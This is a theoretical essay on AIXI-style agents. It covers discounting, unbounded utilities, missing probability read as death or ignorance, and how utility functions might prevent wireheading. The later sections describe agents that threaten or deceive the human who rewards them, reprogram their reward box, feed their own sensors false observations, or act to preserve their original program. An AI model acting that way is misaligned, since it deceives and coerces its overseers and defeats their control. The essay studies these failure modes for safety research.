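Hutter (2006) points out in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that an agent cannot always avoid discounting by maximising its average reward per cycle over an endless life, because this average may not exist. Suppose that light gives a reward of 1 and dark gives 0, and that the agent sees one light, then two darks, four lights, eight darks and so on. The average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3.

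One can fix this by using the lowest level to which the average keeps returning, here 1/3. But the resulting utility function is as discontinuous as possible. The first million cycles have no effect on the long-run average, so after any beginning the utility can still take any value from 0 to 1.

A best policy may then not exist. In a modified version of the waiting example, an agent that first takes action 1 in cycle $t$ receives $1-1/t$ in every later cycle. Its long-run average is $1-1/t$, so waiting one more cycle is again always better, but waiting forever gives an average of 0.

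Taking the best policy for a lifetime of $m$ cycles and letting $m$ grow does not help. If an agent can act only once and receives $1-1/t$ for acting in cycle $t$, it does best to wait until the last cycle, so the limiting agent never acts. In another example, from Hutter, an agent that works for $\sqrt{l}$ days in a row may then take $l$ days of holiday, and only holidays give a reward. With a lifetime of 110 days, it can work for 10 days and take 100 off. With 10,100 days, it can work for 100 and take 10,000 off. The first stretch of work grows with the agent's lifetime, and in the limit the agent never takes a holiday.

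The agent in these examples knows its environment, whereas AIXI's belief is a mixture of environments. A best policy for the mixture might exist even if some environment in it has no best policy. Hutter wrote in 2000 that AIXI with an infinite lifetime also fails in the holiday example, and in the 2007 version he weakened this to "(probably) fails".

### What a fading future leaves open

Hutter's reward sum meets the continuity condition whenever the rewards are bounded and the weights have a finite total. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, two histories that agree for $n$ cycles can differ in utility by at most

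$$\sum_{k>n}d_k,$$

which goes to zero as $n$ grows. With geometric weights that fall by a tenth in each cycle and add up to 1, at most 0.01 is left after 44 cycles. With weights of $1/(k(k+1))$, which also add up to 1, this takes 99 cycles.

With the second set of weights, half of the agent's remaining weight in cycle $k$ is in the next $k$ cycles, so the agent becomes more farsighted as it gets older. Hutter finds this attractive. He objects to a constant horizon because, for every horizon, some task needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Continuity is therefore compatible with a horizon that grows over the agent's life, though it limits from the first cycle how much the distant future can matter.

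The bound uses only the size of the rewards and their weights, so it still holds if each reward depends on the entire history. Yang and colleagues prove that reward machines with discounting are continuous, and so is a goal whose discount also depends on the history.

The agent that wants one light a day has a best policy in every environment because each day counts half as much as the day before, even though no reward per percept could express its goal within each day. Any utility function that ignores everything after a fixed cycle is also continuous, however it scores the cycles up to that point. So for a best policy to exist, the influence of the far future has to fade, but the value of a life does not have to be a sum of the values of its percepts.

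Fading influence also lets a finite problem approximate the agent's endless one. Yang and colleagues cut each history off after $H$ cycles and give it the utility of one arbitrary continuation, which changes its utility by at most $\varepsilon$. A best policy for the shortened problem then loses at most $2\varepsilon$ on the original. For one light a day, a week has 14 cycles, and everything after it is worth at most 1/128. An agent that plans only for the first week loses at most 1/64, though it may have to compare about 268 million complete histories.

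They use this to show that a learning algorithm can come as close to the best policy as one likes, with any desired probability short of certainty. The number of samples it needs depends only on the accuracy, the probability and the numbers of states and actions. By contrast, they had earlier proved that no such guarantee is possible for endless goals written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "light will eventually appear". Their learner works in a Markov environment and can return to the starting state at any time. AIXI cannot restart, and its environment may depend on the whole history, so the guarantee does not carry over to AIXI, although the shortened problem does.

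### Utilities without an upper limit

There may be no best policy even when every policy has a well-defined expected utility, as in the waiting example. If the utility function is unbounded, the expected utilities may be undefined. Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* proves this for universal beliefs.

He assumes that the agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, and that a program can compute a positive lower bound for that probability from the environment's description. The utility must depend only on percepts and be unbounded. For any chosen number, a program must be able to find a finite beginning of a percept sequence that guarantees a utility above that number.

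For example, let the utility be the number of lights before the first dark, or 0 if dark never comes. An environment that shows a googol ($10^{100}$) lights and then dark has a short description, because the number $10^{100}$ has one. If its program is 100 bits long, its weight is about $10^{-30}$, so it adds about $10^{70}$ to the expected utility. Slightly longer programs can produce vastly more lights before the first dark.

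De Blanc lists all programs that might print a number and defines $B(j)$ as the largest number that any of the first $j$ programs prints. $B$ exceeds every computable function $f$ infinitely often, because one can write a program that finds its own position $m$ in the list and prints a number larger than $f(m)$.

Each program that prints a number has a matching environment, which repeats the percepts the agent has already seen, runs the program, and then produces percepts whose utility is at least that number, whatever the agent does. The reciprocal of the environment's probability is at most some computable function of the program's position. Since $B$ exceeds that function infinitely often, infinitely many environments have a utility at least as large as the reciprocal of their probability. Each of them contributes at least 1 to the expected utility, so the sum cannot be finite.

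If the utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is therefore either infinite or undefined. If the utility has no lower limit either, the expected utility is always undefined. More experience does not help, because the matching environments are consistent with everything the agent has seen so far.

De Blanc considers the assumption that utility depends only on percepts perhaps the most philosophically questionable. He compares it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families instead of the families themselves. If utility also depended on actions, the theorem would no longer apply to the agent, but this might not solve the problem. For instance, if pressing the switch reduced utility by a small fixed amount and the total reduction were bounded, the sum would still diverge. He also mentions using an uncomputable utility function or excluding some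 computable environments. He suggests that the simplest solution may be a bounded utility function, and Wyeth and Hutter allow only bounded utility functions.

In *universal agents and utility functions*, Anja Heinisch instead considers an agent with finitely many possible percepts and a finite lifetime. There are then only finitely many complete histories, so even a utility function with no general upper limit has a largest value among them, and its expected utility is always finite. A finite lifetime also guarantees continuity, since nothing happens after the last cycle. If the set of percepts is infinite, the divergence problem returns. For that case, Heinisch considers allowing infinite utilities by using a number system with infinitely large and infinitely small numbers, but notes that a best action is still guaranteed only under a finiteness condition.

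A finite lifetime does not remove the influence of improbable environments with enormous utilities. Suppose an agent lives for $m$ cycles and its utility is the number of lights before the first dark. Its utility is at most $m$, but its expected utility grows without limit as $m$ does, and its best first action may change with $m$. Heinisch herself calls the finite horizon a very problematic assumption. In 2007, Hutter was unsure whether the choice of lifetime would matter much, as long as it was large and simple to describe, and suggested $2^{2^{16}}$ cycles as an example.

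## Missing probability read as death or as ignorance

Utility-based AIXI needs a utility for histories that end, because some of the programs in its belief stop producing percepts. A program might print ten percepts and then run forever without printing an eleventh. No algorithm can identify all such programs, so AIXI cannot discard them in advance. One can define a mixture that leaves them out, but *On the Computability of AIXI* reports that for sequence prediction this mixture is not even limit-computable.

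In the light example, suppose the agent considers the working switch (weight 1/8), the crossed wires (weight 1/16), and a third program that is five bits long (weight 1/32). The third program gives light if the agent presses the switch in the first cycle, and then produces nothing more. If the agent presses and sees light, the crossed wires are ruled out, and the working switch has four times the weight of the third program. The probabilities for the second percept therefore add up to only 4/5.

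Mathematicians call such a belief a semimeasure. The probability missing after history $h$ and action $a$ is

$$L(ha)=1-\sum_e \xi(e\mid ha).$$

### Lives that break off

AIXI's original formula multiplies the rewards of each complete life by its probability. If a life breaks off early, the formula counts none of its rewards, including those the agent had already received. *On the Computability of AIXI* gives an example in which one action yields a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, while another yields 0.01 and leads to an endless life without further rewards. The formula assigns the first action a value of 0, so the agent chooses the second.

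One can fix this by counting each reward with the probability that the agent is still there to receive it:

$$V^\pi=\sum_{t}\sum_{h_t} d_t\,r_t\;\xi^\pi(h_t),$$

where $\xi^\pi(h_t)$ is the probability of reaching history $h_t$ under policy $\pi$. This is the recursive value function. It gives the first action its full value of 1. If the probabilities sum to one, it agrees with the original formula.

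The repair works because a reward sum has an obvious value at every point in a life, the total so far. A utility function over complete histories has no such running total. Backward induction with $u$ in place of the rewards gives every broken-off life a value of zero, as the original formula does, but the zero of a VNM scale is arbitrary. If all complete lives have utilities between 5 and 6, breaking off is far worse than any of them, and if their utilities lie between −6 and −5, it is far better. So anyone who replaces the rewards with a general utility function has to decide what the missing probability means.

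### Missing probability as death

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the agent's estimate of the chance that it will die. Death here means only that the agent receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. Without a new percept, the agent can't act again, because its policy needs a history that ends in a percept.

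They compare reading missing probability as death with a more familiar model, in which the agent enters a state that it can never leave. To convert one model into the other, they add a death percept that has a reward of 0, receives exactly the missing probability, and repeats forever once it appears. They prove that every policy has the same value in both models. An agent whose belief is a semimeasure therefore behaves as if death gave a reward of 0 in every cycle, even though no one specified that reward.

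If missing probability is read as death, a general utility function must assign a utility to every finite history as well as every infinite one. Wyeth and Hutter prove that exactly one probability distribution over finite and infinite histories fits a given semimeasure under this interpretation. It gives each finite history the probability that the interaction ends there. Expected utility is then an ordinary average, and the VNM theorem applies to lotteries over this larger set of outcomes.

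Their "perilous" environment shows how much the end of a life can matter. In each cycle, action 1 pays 1 and is safe. Action 2 pays 2 with probability 1/2, and otherwise the interaction ends before the agent is paid. The discount weights are $2^{-t}$, so they add up to 1. Always choosing 1 is worth

$$\sum_{t\ge1}2^{-t}\cdot1=1.$$

An agent that always chooses 2 receives the payment in cycle $t$ only if it has survived $t$ risks, which has probability $2^{-t}$. If death pays nothing, its policy is worth

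$$\sum_{t\ge1}2^{-t}\cdot2\cdot2^{-t}=\frac23.$$

The agent should therefore choose 1.

This conclusion depends on the rewards being positive. Martin and colleagues consider an agent that knows its environment and always has at least one action whose value is not zero. If its rewards are bounded and never negative, it avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death. If all its rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can, because death has a value of 0 and survival has a negative value. They tentatively suggest that designers could use this as a safeguard by building an agent that would destroy itself once it became able to. They add that such an agent would itself be a safety risk.

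The agent's estimate of its chance of dying can also become very inaccurate. Suppose it gives probability 0.9 to the perilous environment and 0.1 to a safe version, in which action 2 always gives a reward of 2. Always choosing action 2 is worth 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, so the agent chooses action 1. Now suppose someone forces it to choose action 2 twice and it survives. Survival was four times as likely in the safe version, so the odds in favor of the perilous environment drop from 9 to 1 to 9 to 4. If we rescale the remaining weights to sum to one, always choosing action 2 is now worth about 1.08, so the agent keeps choosing it even if the environment really is perilous.

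Martin and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Each time the agent survives a real risk, it shifts belief from the true environment to the safe version. In a computable environment, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying in the next cycle goes to zero along the history it experiences, whatever the true risk is. Only the agent's own death could be evidence against the safe version, and the agent never observes that. However, an agent that avoids the dangerous action gathers no evidence that the action is safe. Without the two forced choices, the agent in the example would choose 1 forever and go on believing that 2 is probably dangerous.

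### Missing probability as ignorance

One can also take a program's stopping to mean only that it makes no further predictions. In an informal account of the work, *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, Wyeth points out that AIXI's programs describe only what the agent perceives. A program's output can therefore end without the world ending or the agent dying.

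On the ignorance reading, the missing probability belongs to some continuation of the history, but the belief does not determine which. The belief therefore corresponds to a set of probability distributions, called the core, which contains every distribution $p$ with $p(A)\ge\xi^\pi(A)$ for every set $A$ of histories. Representing partial knowledge by a set of distributions is the basic idea of the field of imprecise probability.

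In the light example, suppose the agent presses the switch twice. After rescaling, the weights are 4/7 for the working switch, 2/7 for the crossed wires and 1/7 for the program that stops after one light. The belief therefore gives at least 4/7 to 11 and at least 2/7 to 00. The last 1/7 can be split between 11 and 10 in any proportion, so the minimum for 10 alone is 0, but the minimum for 11 and 10 together is 5/7. In an ordinary probability distribution, the probability of the pair would be the sum of the two separate values, which here is only 4/7.

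To rank policies, the agent needs a rule that turns this set into one number. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954. For a bounded utility function $u$ and a semimeasure $\nu$ that gives the set of all histories a total of 1, it is

$$\oint u\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty \nu(u\ge b)\,db+\int_{-\infty}^0\big[\nu(u\ge b)-1\big]\,db,$$

where $\nu(u\ge b)$ is the probability that $\nu$ gives to the set of histories whose utility is at least $b$. If the utilities are never negative, the second integral is zero, and one can picture the first as the area under a curve that shows, for each $b$, the probability of reaching at least $b$. For an ordinary probability distribution, the formula gives the expected utility.

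With $u(11)=1$, $u(10)=0.6$, $u(01)=0.4$ and $u(00)=0$, the agent that presses twice reaches any utility level up to 0.6 with probability 5/7, since both 11 and 10 reach it. Only 11 reaches levels between 0.6 and 1, with probability 4/7. The integral is 0.6 × 5/7 + 0.4 × 4/7, or about 0.66.

A shorter calculation gives the same result. For any finite history $h$, let

$$\underline u(h)=\inf_{h'\text{ begins with }h}u(h')$$

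be the utility of its worst continuation. After one light, the worst continuation is 10, with utility 0.6. The expected value is 4/7 × 1 + 2/7 × 0 + 1/7 × 0.6, which is again about 0.66. Wyeth and Hutter's Lemma 12 states that for non-negative utility functions the two methods always agree:

$$\oint u\,d\nu=\int\underline u\,dP_\nu,$$

where $P_\nu$ is the distribution over finite and infinite histories from the death reading. They also cite a general result from the 1990s by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, by which the Choquet integral is the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the core gives. An agent that maximises it picks the policy with the best worst case. Wyeth pictures a malevolent opponent who may move the missing 1/7 to any continuation of the first light, and who puts all of it on 10.

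Lemma 12 also means that, as far as the agent's choices are concerned, the ignorance reading is a special case of the death reading, in which each finite history has the utility of its worst continuation. The converse is false. If the agent that wants to see light exactly once dies after one light, it is natural to say that it succeeded and to give that history a utility of 1. A worst-case calculation over complete histories would give it 0, because a second light could follow.

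### Where the two readings agree

For the usual kind of reward, nobody has to choose between the readings. Wyeth and Hutter's Theorem 11 states that if the rewards come from a finite set of non-negative numbers that includes 0, then

$$V_\nu^\pi=\oint\Big(\sum_t d_t\,r_t\Big)\,d\nu^\pi .$$

The recursive value function, in which a dead agent keeps the reward it has received and gets no more, equals the worst case over everything that might follow. This is because the worst possible continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, which adds nothing to the total so far.

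The perilous environment does not meet the condition, since its only rewards are 1 and 2. Wyeth and Hutter note that always choosing 2 therefore has a higher Choquet integral than its recursive value of 2/3. They do not give the number, but it is easy to derive. The worst continuation pays 1 in every missing cycle. In cycle $t$ the agent gets 2 with probability $2^{-t}$ and counts on 1 otherwise, so the value is

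$$\sum_{t\ge1}2^{-t}\big[2\cdot2^{-t}+1\cdot(1-2^{-t})\big]=1+\frac13=\frac43.$$

Always choosing action 1 leaves no probability missing and is still worth 1. With the same rewards and belief, an agent that reads missing probability as death chooses action 1, while one that reads it as ignorance chooses action 2.

The 4/3 allows for action 2 yielding 1, which never happens in this environment. The rule that action 2 yields 2 is part of the prediction that has ended, so the worst case ranges over all histories that can be written with the available percepts, including those that break the rule.

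### Subtracting the same amount from every reward

Subtracting 2 from every reward changes the reward to −1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2. If no probability were missing, this would not affect the agent's choices.

Under the death reading, always choosing 2 is now worth 0, because the agent receives 0 while it lives and 0 afterwards. Always choosing 1 is worth −1. The agent that used to avoid the risk now takes it, as Martin and colleagues' theorems would lead one to expect. Under the ignorance reading, the worst continuation pays −1 in each missing cycle, and always choosing 2 is worth

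$$\sum_{t\ge1}2^{-t}\big[0\cdot2^{-t}-1\cdot(1-2^{-t})\big]=-1+\frac13=-\frac23.$$

This is still better than −1, so the agent keeps to its choice. Both of its values have fallen by exactly 2.

The death reading is consistent with the VNM theorem. The theorem allows adding a constant to the utility of every outcome, and under the death reading the outcomes include lives that ended. Subtracting 2 from every reward lowers the utility of an endless life by 2 and the utility of a life with $n$ percepts by $2(1-2^{-n})$. A life that ends before the first percept keeps its utility of 0. Because the subtraction doesn't lower every utility by the same amount, it changes the agent's preferences.

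Keeping them unchanged requires lowering the utility of the finite histories by 2 as well. In Martin and colleagues' model, this means giving the death percept a reward of −2. Always choosing 2 is then worth 2/3 − 2 = −4/3, and the agent goes back to choosing 1. The table compares the two policies in all these cases. The value of 2/3 and the original value of 1 come from Wyeth and Hutter's paper, and the rest follow from their definitions.

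| | Death: always 1 | Death: always 2 | Ignorance: always 1 | Ignorance: always 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Every reward lowered by 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2/3 |
| Every history's utility lowered by 2 | −1 | −4/3 | −1 | −2/3 |

A designer who chooses a reward range also unknowingly sets the utility of death. Death counts as zero reward, so it is the worst possible outcome when rewards range from 0 to 1 and the best when they range from −1 to 0. With a utility function over finite and infinite histories, the designer must do the extra work of stating that utility explicitly.

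### Approximating the values from below

The treatment of missing probability also affects how well a computer can approximate the values. A function is lower semicomputable if a program can output increasing lower bounds that converge to its true value. The universal mixture ξ is lower semicomputable because a program can run all hypotheses in parallel and add the weight of each one once it has produced the right percepts, so the estimates never decrease.

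The probability that a life ends after a given history does not have the property, because it equals the probability of reaching that history minus the probability of continuing. When the estimate of the probability of continuing rises, the estimate of the probability of ending falls.

To see the effect on expected utility, leave the actions aside and consider only lives that end after history $h$ or one percept later. They contribute

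$$u(h)\Big[\xi(h)-\sum_e\xi(he)\Big]+\sum_e\xi(he)\,u(he)=\xi(h)\,u(h)+\sum_e\xi(he)\,\big[u(he)-u(h)\big].$$

If $u(h)$ is non-negative and no further percept can lower the utility, all the factors on the right are non-negative, so the estimate of the total rises as the estimates of ξ rise. If some percept lowers the utility, a higher estimate of ξ for that percept lowers the total, so the program can never rule out that its current estimate of the total is too high.

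Under the ignorance reading, $u(h)$ is the utility of the worst continuation, so no percept can take the agent below it. Theorem 16 of Wyeth and Hutter's *AIXI with general utility functions* is based on this idea. Suppose that $u$ is continuous, non-negative and lower semicomputable. Then the Choquet value of a policy is lower semicomputable if the probabilities that the policy and the environment jointly give to histories are. The best value that any policy can achieve is lower semicomputable if the environment is. Wyeth and Hutter only sketch the proof, and they advise most people to wait for a more complete journal version. That version does not seem to have appeared. The record of the December 2025 preprint lists only the 2025 conference proceedings as the place of publication.

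The theorem covers ordinary rewards between 0 and 1, because the two readings agree there. It does not extend to the death reading with negative rewards, because a reward of −1 takes the agent below its total so far, and in that case estimates may have to fall. Negating every reward in a non-negative set that includes 0 makes the values approximable from above and typically no longer from below.

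An agent that only has to act well needs a weaker property, a limit-computable policy. *On the Computability of AIXI* shows that AIXI is not limit-computable when the agent lives forever, although Hutter had described it as such. One difficulty is that a program cannot easily establish that two actions have exactly the same value. Another is that the original formula counts only lives that never end, which makes the values harder to approximate. Under that formula, even a nearly best policy is not limit-computable for some universal machines. The recursive value function removes the second difficulty, and accepting a policy within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best removes the first. With both changes and non-negative rewards, a limit-computable policy exists for any $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ may even shrink over time.

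Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that Theorem 16 does not directly improve on this result, which needs only limit-computable values. Lower bounds are useful elsewhere, for example in showing that AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI with limited program length and computing time, approaches the ideal agent.

The choice of reading may matter less for approximation than one might expect from the theorem. Suppose a program can compute $u$ and, for any $\varepsilon$, find a number of cycles after which the utility changes by at most $\varepsilon$. Then a finite number of probabilities determines each policy's expected utility to within $\varepsilon$. Estimates of these probabilities converge, and so do estimates of the differences between them, which are the chances of dying. A program should therefore be able to settle on a nearly best initial plan under either reading, even with negative rewards,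 though it cannot give a guaranteed lower bound along the way.

### Doubts about both readings

Wyeth and Hutter say that they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. In an informal account, Wyeth calls the death reading "flawed in both directions". Programs are more likely to stop after histories that have a short description. Some of these histories may involve the agent's destruction, but many others, such as a long run of identical percepts, may have nothing to do with it. AIXI could also expect its machine to be destroyed without expecting its percepts to end. For example, it might predict that the camera image will go black and that its actions will stop having any effect, and a program that describes this never has to stop.

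This second point seems especially damaging to the idea of controlling an agent through the sign of its rewards. If AIXI expects a black screen with the usual stream of rewards after its machine breaks, it values that event by the rewards it predicts, and the implicit zero does not affect the result.

Not knowing how a history continues doesn't justify the worst-case rule, which assumes that it continues badly. Wyeth and Hutter concede that the ignorance reading "does not inherently justify pessimism". An optimistic agent could just as well assume the best continuation. In the perilous environment, the best continuation would give a reward of 2 in every missing cycle, so always choosing 2 would be worth 2.

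Wyeth mentions a technical argument for pessimism. For some utility functions, a short program can behave as expected up to a certain simple history and then always produce the percept that leaves the agent with the worst prospects. The universal mixture gives such a program considerable weight, so AIXI may already assign a fairly high probability to bad continuations. But under similar conditions another short program produces the best prospects, so the mixture might act more like a rule that weighs the best case against the worst. A reader's simpler argument for pessimism, in a comment on the post, is that an agent cannot optimise what it cannot predict, so the outcomes it cannot predict will probably be worse than those it can control.

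Solomonoff normalisation, the rescaling that Leike and Hutter's knowledge-seeking agent uses, avoids the choice between the two readings by reassigning the missing probability to the programs that still make predictions. In the perilous environment, this removes the danger. Action 2 then gives a reward of 2 in every cycle and has a value of 2, as it does for the optimist. Because the probabilities now sum to one, subtracting 2 from every reward doesn't change which action the agent chooses.

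Normalising the mixture is reckless if the interaction really can end, but fairly sensible if the missing probability only reflects programs that stop producing output. Wyeth cites some evidence in favor of normalising. The normalised mixture can learn to predict the regular bits of a sequence whose other bits come from an adversary, while the original mixture can fail to do so. The normalised mixture is still limit-computable, but no longer lower semicomputable. Wyeth and Hutter also see no canonical way to redistribute the missing probability. For example, completing each program's predictions separately before combining them would generally produce a different belief.

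## Whether a utility function stops the agent from seeking the signal

A designer who rewards AIXI usually wants something other than the rewards, such as a well-lit room. But AIXI's formula contains only the rewards, so the agent will take any action that raises them, whether or not the room is lit. This is the main practical reason people have given for replacing rewards with a utility function.

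### Bob and the button

In *universal agents and utility functions*, Anja Heinisch imagines that AIXI receives a reward whenever a man called Bob pushes a button. A sufficiently clever agent will work out that, instead of pleasing Bob, it can threaten him, deceive him or get someone else to take his place. If a small box computes the reward instead, the agent may find a way to reprogram the box. Hibbard (2014) notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that Hutter's 2005 book also discusses an AIXI that manipulates or threatens the humans who reward it.

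People call this kind of behaviour wireheading, after a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centres of their brains.

Heinisch's alternative to rewards is a utility function over whole histories, which she calls "strictly harder" to specify but also "strictly safer". But reward sums are utility functions too, so the new framework still includes the agent that threatens Bob. It is safer only if the designer picks a function without the same fault.

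Dewey (2011) similarly argued in *Learning What to Value* that agents built to maximise reward will alter their environments to get it, whether or not this achieves what their designers wanted. His alternative, the observation-utility maximiser, applies a fixed utility function to its history of actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter later defined this kind of agent rigorously.

### The delusion box

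Ring and Orseau tested several goals against a device they call the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors. In each cycle the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a small program to the box. The world produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. If the program changes nothing, the agent receives the original observation.

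Their reinforcement-learning agent, of which AIXI is a special case, programs the box to report the maximum reward of 1 in every cycle. It has to believe strongly enough that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of $\bar r$ without the box, it will start using the box at the latest when

$$P(\text{box})>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

For an average reward of 0.7, the threshold is about 0.77. The bound is cautious because it assumes the agent would get nothing from trying to use a box that isn't there.

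Their goal-seeking agent has no reward signal. Its utility is 1 when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and each cycle of delay halves the value of success. This agent uses the box too. Suppose the agent needs ten cycles to bring about the right observations in the world, but the box can display a two-observation sequence that also meets the goal. The agent will then use the box if it thinks the probability that the box exists is above $2^{2-10}$, or 1/256.

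A third agent, which tries to predict its next observation correctly, programs the box to show something predictable. Only the knowledge-seeking agent, which prefers improbable histories, does not use the box all the time. It wrote the box's program itself, so it can learn nothing from the output about the world behind the box. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that knows its environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly. They present all these results as "statements" with "arguments", and give full proofs only where they can.

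The reinforcement-learning agent loses less by using the box than the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents do. It only has to overwrite its reward and can keep observing the world, while they have to overwrite their observations and so can no longer see the world. In a second set-up, the environment can also rewrite the agent's program. A reinforcement-learning agent with a box then has an unlimited supply of reward, which it can lose only if something changes its program. Ring and Orseau argue that, under some special conditions, it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its original program.

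Replacing rewards with a utility function does not always solve the problem. The goal-seeking agent has a utility function but still deceives itself, because that function depends only on what the agent observes. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the delusion box, but it is no use to a designer who wants a specific outcome, such as a lit room.

### A lamp and a camera

Suppose an agent with a camera acts once. Action L lights a real lamp with probability 0.7. Action R shines a small bulb into the camera, so the agent always sees light, but the lamp stays dark. The agent knows all this, so it has nothing to learn about how the world works or what its designer values.

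If the agent's utility is 1 for seeing light and 0 for seeing dark, L is worth 0.7 and R is worth 1, so the agent chooses R. A reward of 1 for light would have led to the same choice.

A utility function over histories can also take actions into account. If the designer gives the history "R, then light" a utility of 0, the agent will choose L. But the agent will exploit any flaw in the utility function, such as a way of tampering that the designer overlooked. If the agent can also hold a photograph of a lit lamp in front of the camera (action S), and the designer did not think of that, S has a utility of 1 and the agent chooses it. Alex Mennen makes this point about Heinisch's proposal in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*.

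The designer actually cares about the lamp, and a utility function that depended on the lamp's state would make R and S worthless without referring to either.

| Utility depends on | L: switch on lamp | R: bulb in camera | S: photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the camera shows | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| The history, with a penalty for R | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Whether the lamp is lit | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

The designer could be cautious and give light a utility of 1 only after L, and 0 after any other action. That rules out unforeseen tricks, but also unforeseen good ideas. If a fourth action would repair the wiring and light the lamp with probability 0.95, the agent would ignore it.

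### Utility over programs

The lamp's state is not part of any percept, so it is not obvious how AIXI's formula could refer to it. Mennen's answer uses the programs in the agent's belief. Each program is deterministic, so the program and the agent's actions together settle everything that happens in that possible world, including events that the agent never observes. Mennen therefore defines utility on a program $q$ and a sequence of actions, and moves it inside the sum over programs:

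$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,e_1\ldots e_m} u(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\;2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Replacing $u$ with the sum of rewards gives AIXI's original formula. The rewards could be placed outside the inner sum because they are the same for every program that produces the same percepts, but the new utility can differ between two such programs.

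In the lamp example, programs in which L works have 0.7 of the weight, and programs in which it fails have 0.3. After R, all of them show light while the lamp stays dark. L is therefore worth 0.7 and R is worth 0. Mennen concludes that there is "no danger of the agent wireheading".

One can turn this back into a utility function over histories by averaging over the programs that fit each history $h$:

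$$\bar u(h)=\frac{\sum_{q\text{ fits }h}u(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,2^{-\ell(q)}}{\sum_{q\text{ fits }h}2^{-\ell(q)}}.$$

An agent that maximises the expected value of $\bar u$ makes exactly the same choices, so a utility function over histories can express everything Mennen's proposal can. Mennen's version leaves the designer less to specify. A designer who writes $\bar u$ directly has to foresee what each action does to the lamp, but with Mennen's version the designer only has to describe a lit lamp, and the agent uses its belief to predict what its actions do. The drawback is that $\bar u$ depends on that belief, so giving the agent a different belief changes its preferences over histories, though not its utility function over programs.

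The agent can also be wrong about the lamp. Suppose the agent does not know what R does, but has seen light every time it tried R. In some programs R lights the lamp, and in others R only shines light into the camera. If the programs of the first kind are one bit shorter, they have 2/3 of the weight, so R is worth 0.67 and the agent still chooses L. If they are two bits shorter, R is worth 0.8 and the agent chooses R. Seeing more light after R does not change these weights, because both kinds of program predict it.

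But this agent has a reason to investigate. Suppose the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the agent can first look at the lamp through a second camera without losing any utility. It would then use R if R lights the lamp and L otherwise, which is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.7 = 0.9. An agent that values only what the first camera shows gains nothing by looking, because R is already worth 1 to it. Having a reason to investigate seems to me a clearer advantage than immunity from wireheading.

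If two programs give the same percepts whatever the agent does, the agent cannot tell them apart by investigating, so the choice between them depends only on their lengths.

### Programs without a lamp

Mennen's function $u$ has to determine whether any given program contains a lit lamp. One program might store the lamp as a single bit, another might simulate every atom in the room, and a third might contain no lamp. The third can predict the camera just by outputting light after R, and light or dark after L in the right pattern. It may well be the shortest of the three, and would then have the most weight, but nothing in it corresponds to the difference between a lit lamp and a lit camera.

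Richer experience should help. If the agent can also see shadows on the wall and feel the warmth of the bulb, a program that keeps track of a lamp may be the shortest way to predict all of these together. But a short program can predict every percept without representing what the designer cares about. The problem gets worse if the real world is too complex for any program in the mixture to reproduce exactly. The agent then has only approximations, and the ones that predict the camera best may be inaccurate about the lamp.

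### Utility over a learned model

Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* addresses this problem by having the agent learn first and attach its goal to the result afterwards. His agent uses the single most probable program for its history,

$$\lambda(h)=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q),$$

where $\rho(q)$ is the program's initial weight. The programs here may include random choices, so even a known program $q$ can go through different sequences of internal states $z$ and still produce the same history. The agent averages over them:

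$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\;u_q(h,z).$$

The designer doesn't know in advance what $q$ will look like, so the original goal is a description that the agent must match to something in the learned program. Hibbard's example is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The description might include a name, an address and photographs.

He works through two small examples. In the first, the world has three hidden bits, $s$, $r$ and $v$. In each cycle, $r$ takes the old value of $s$, and $v$ takes the old value of $r$. The new $s$ is 1 if the old $r$ and $v$ differed and 0 if they matched, except that it flips with probability 1%. The agent sees only $s$ and $v$, and can replace both with values it chooses. It gets a utility of 1 whenever a separate part of its action matches "the environment variable that is not observed", which is $r$.

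The agent can discover that a third bit exists. Without the random flips, the two visible bits usually go through a cycle of seven steps, which two bits alone cannot produce. Hibbard used a short program to check 1,458 candidate models of the simplest suitable kind, and only the correct rules fitted (in two versions that differ in the order of $r$ and $v$).

Once it has this model, the agent gains nothing from false observations. As long as it watches $s$, it knows what $r$ will be in the next cycle. If it replaces its observations, it misses the random flips, its estimates of $r$ get worse, and its expected utility falls towards 1/2. In the second example, the agent has to predict a bit that it can see. It expects 0.875 per cycle if it keeps watching and 0.5 if it doesn't.

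Hibbard acknowledges that these are demonstrations rather than a general proof. They also depend on the random flips. In a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would neither lose nor gain anything if it stopped watching.

The method fails if the description matches nothing in the model, and it could go wrong if it matches the wrong thing. Hibbard thinks it should work for agents in the physical world, which designers know a good deal about, but not in arbitrary environments. This restriction matters for AIXI because its mixture covers every computable environment. He replies that using a reward signal also requires a strong assumption, that the rewards from the environment accurately reflect what the agent should be doing.

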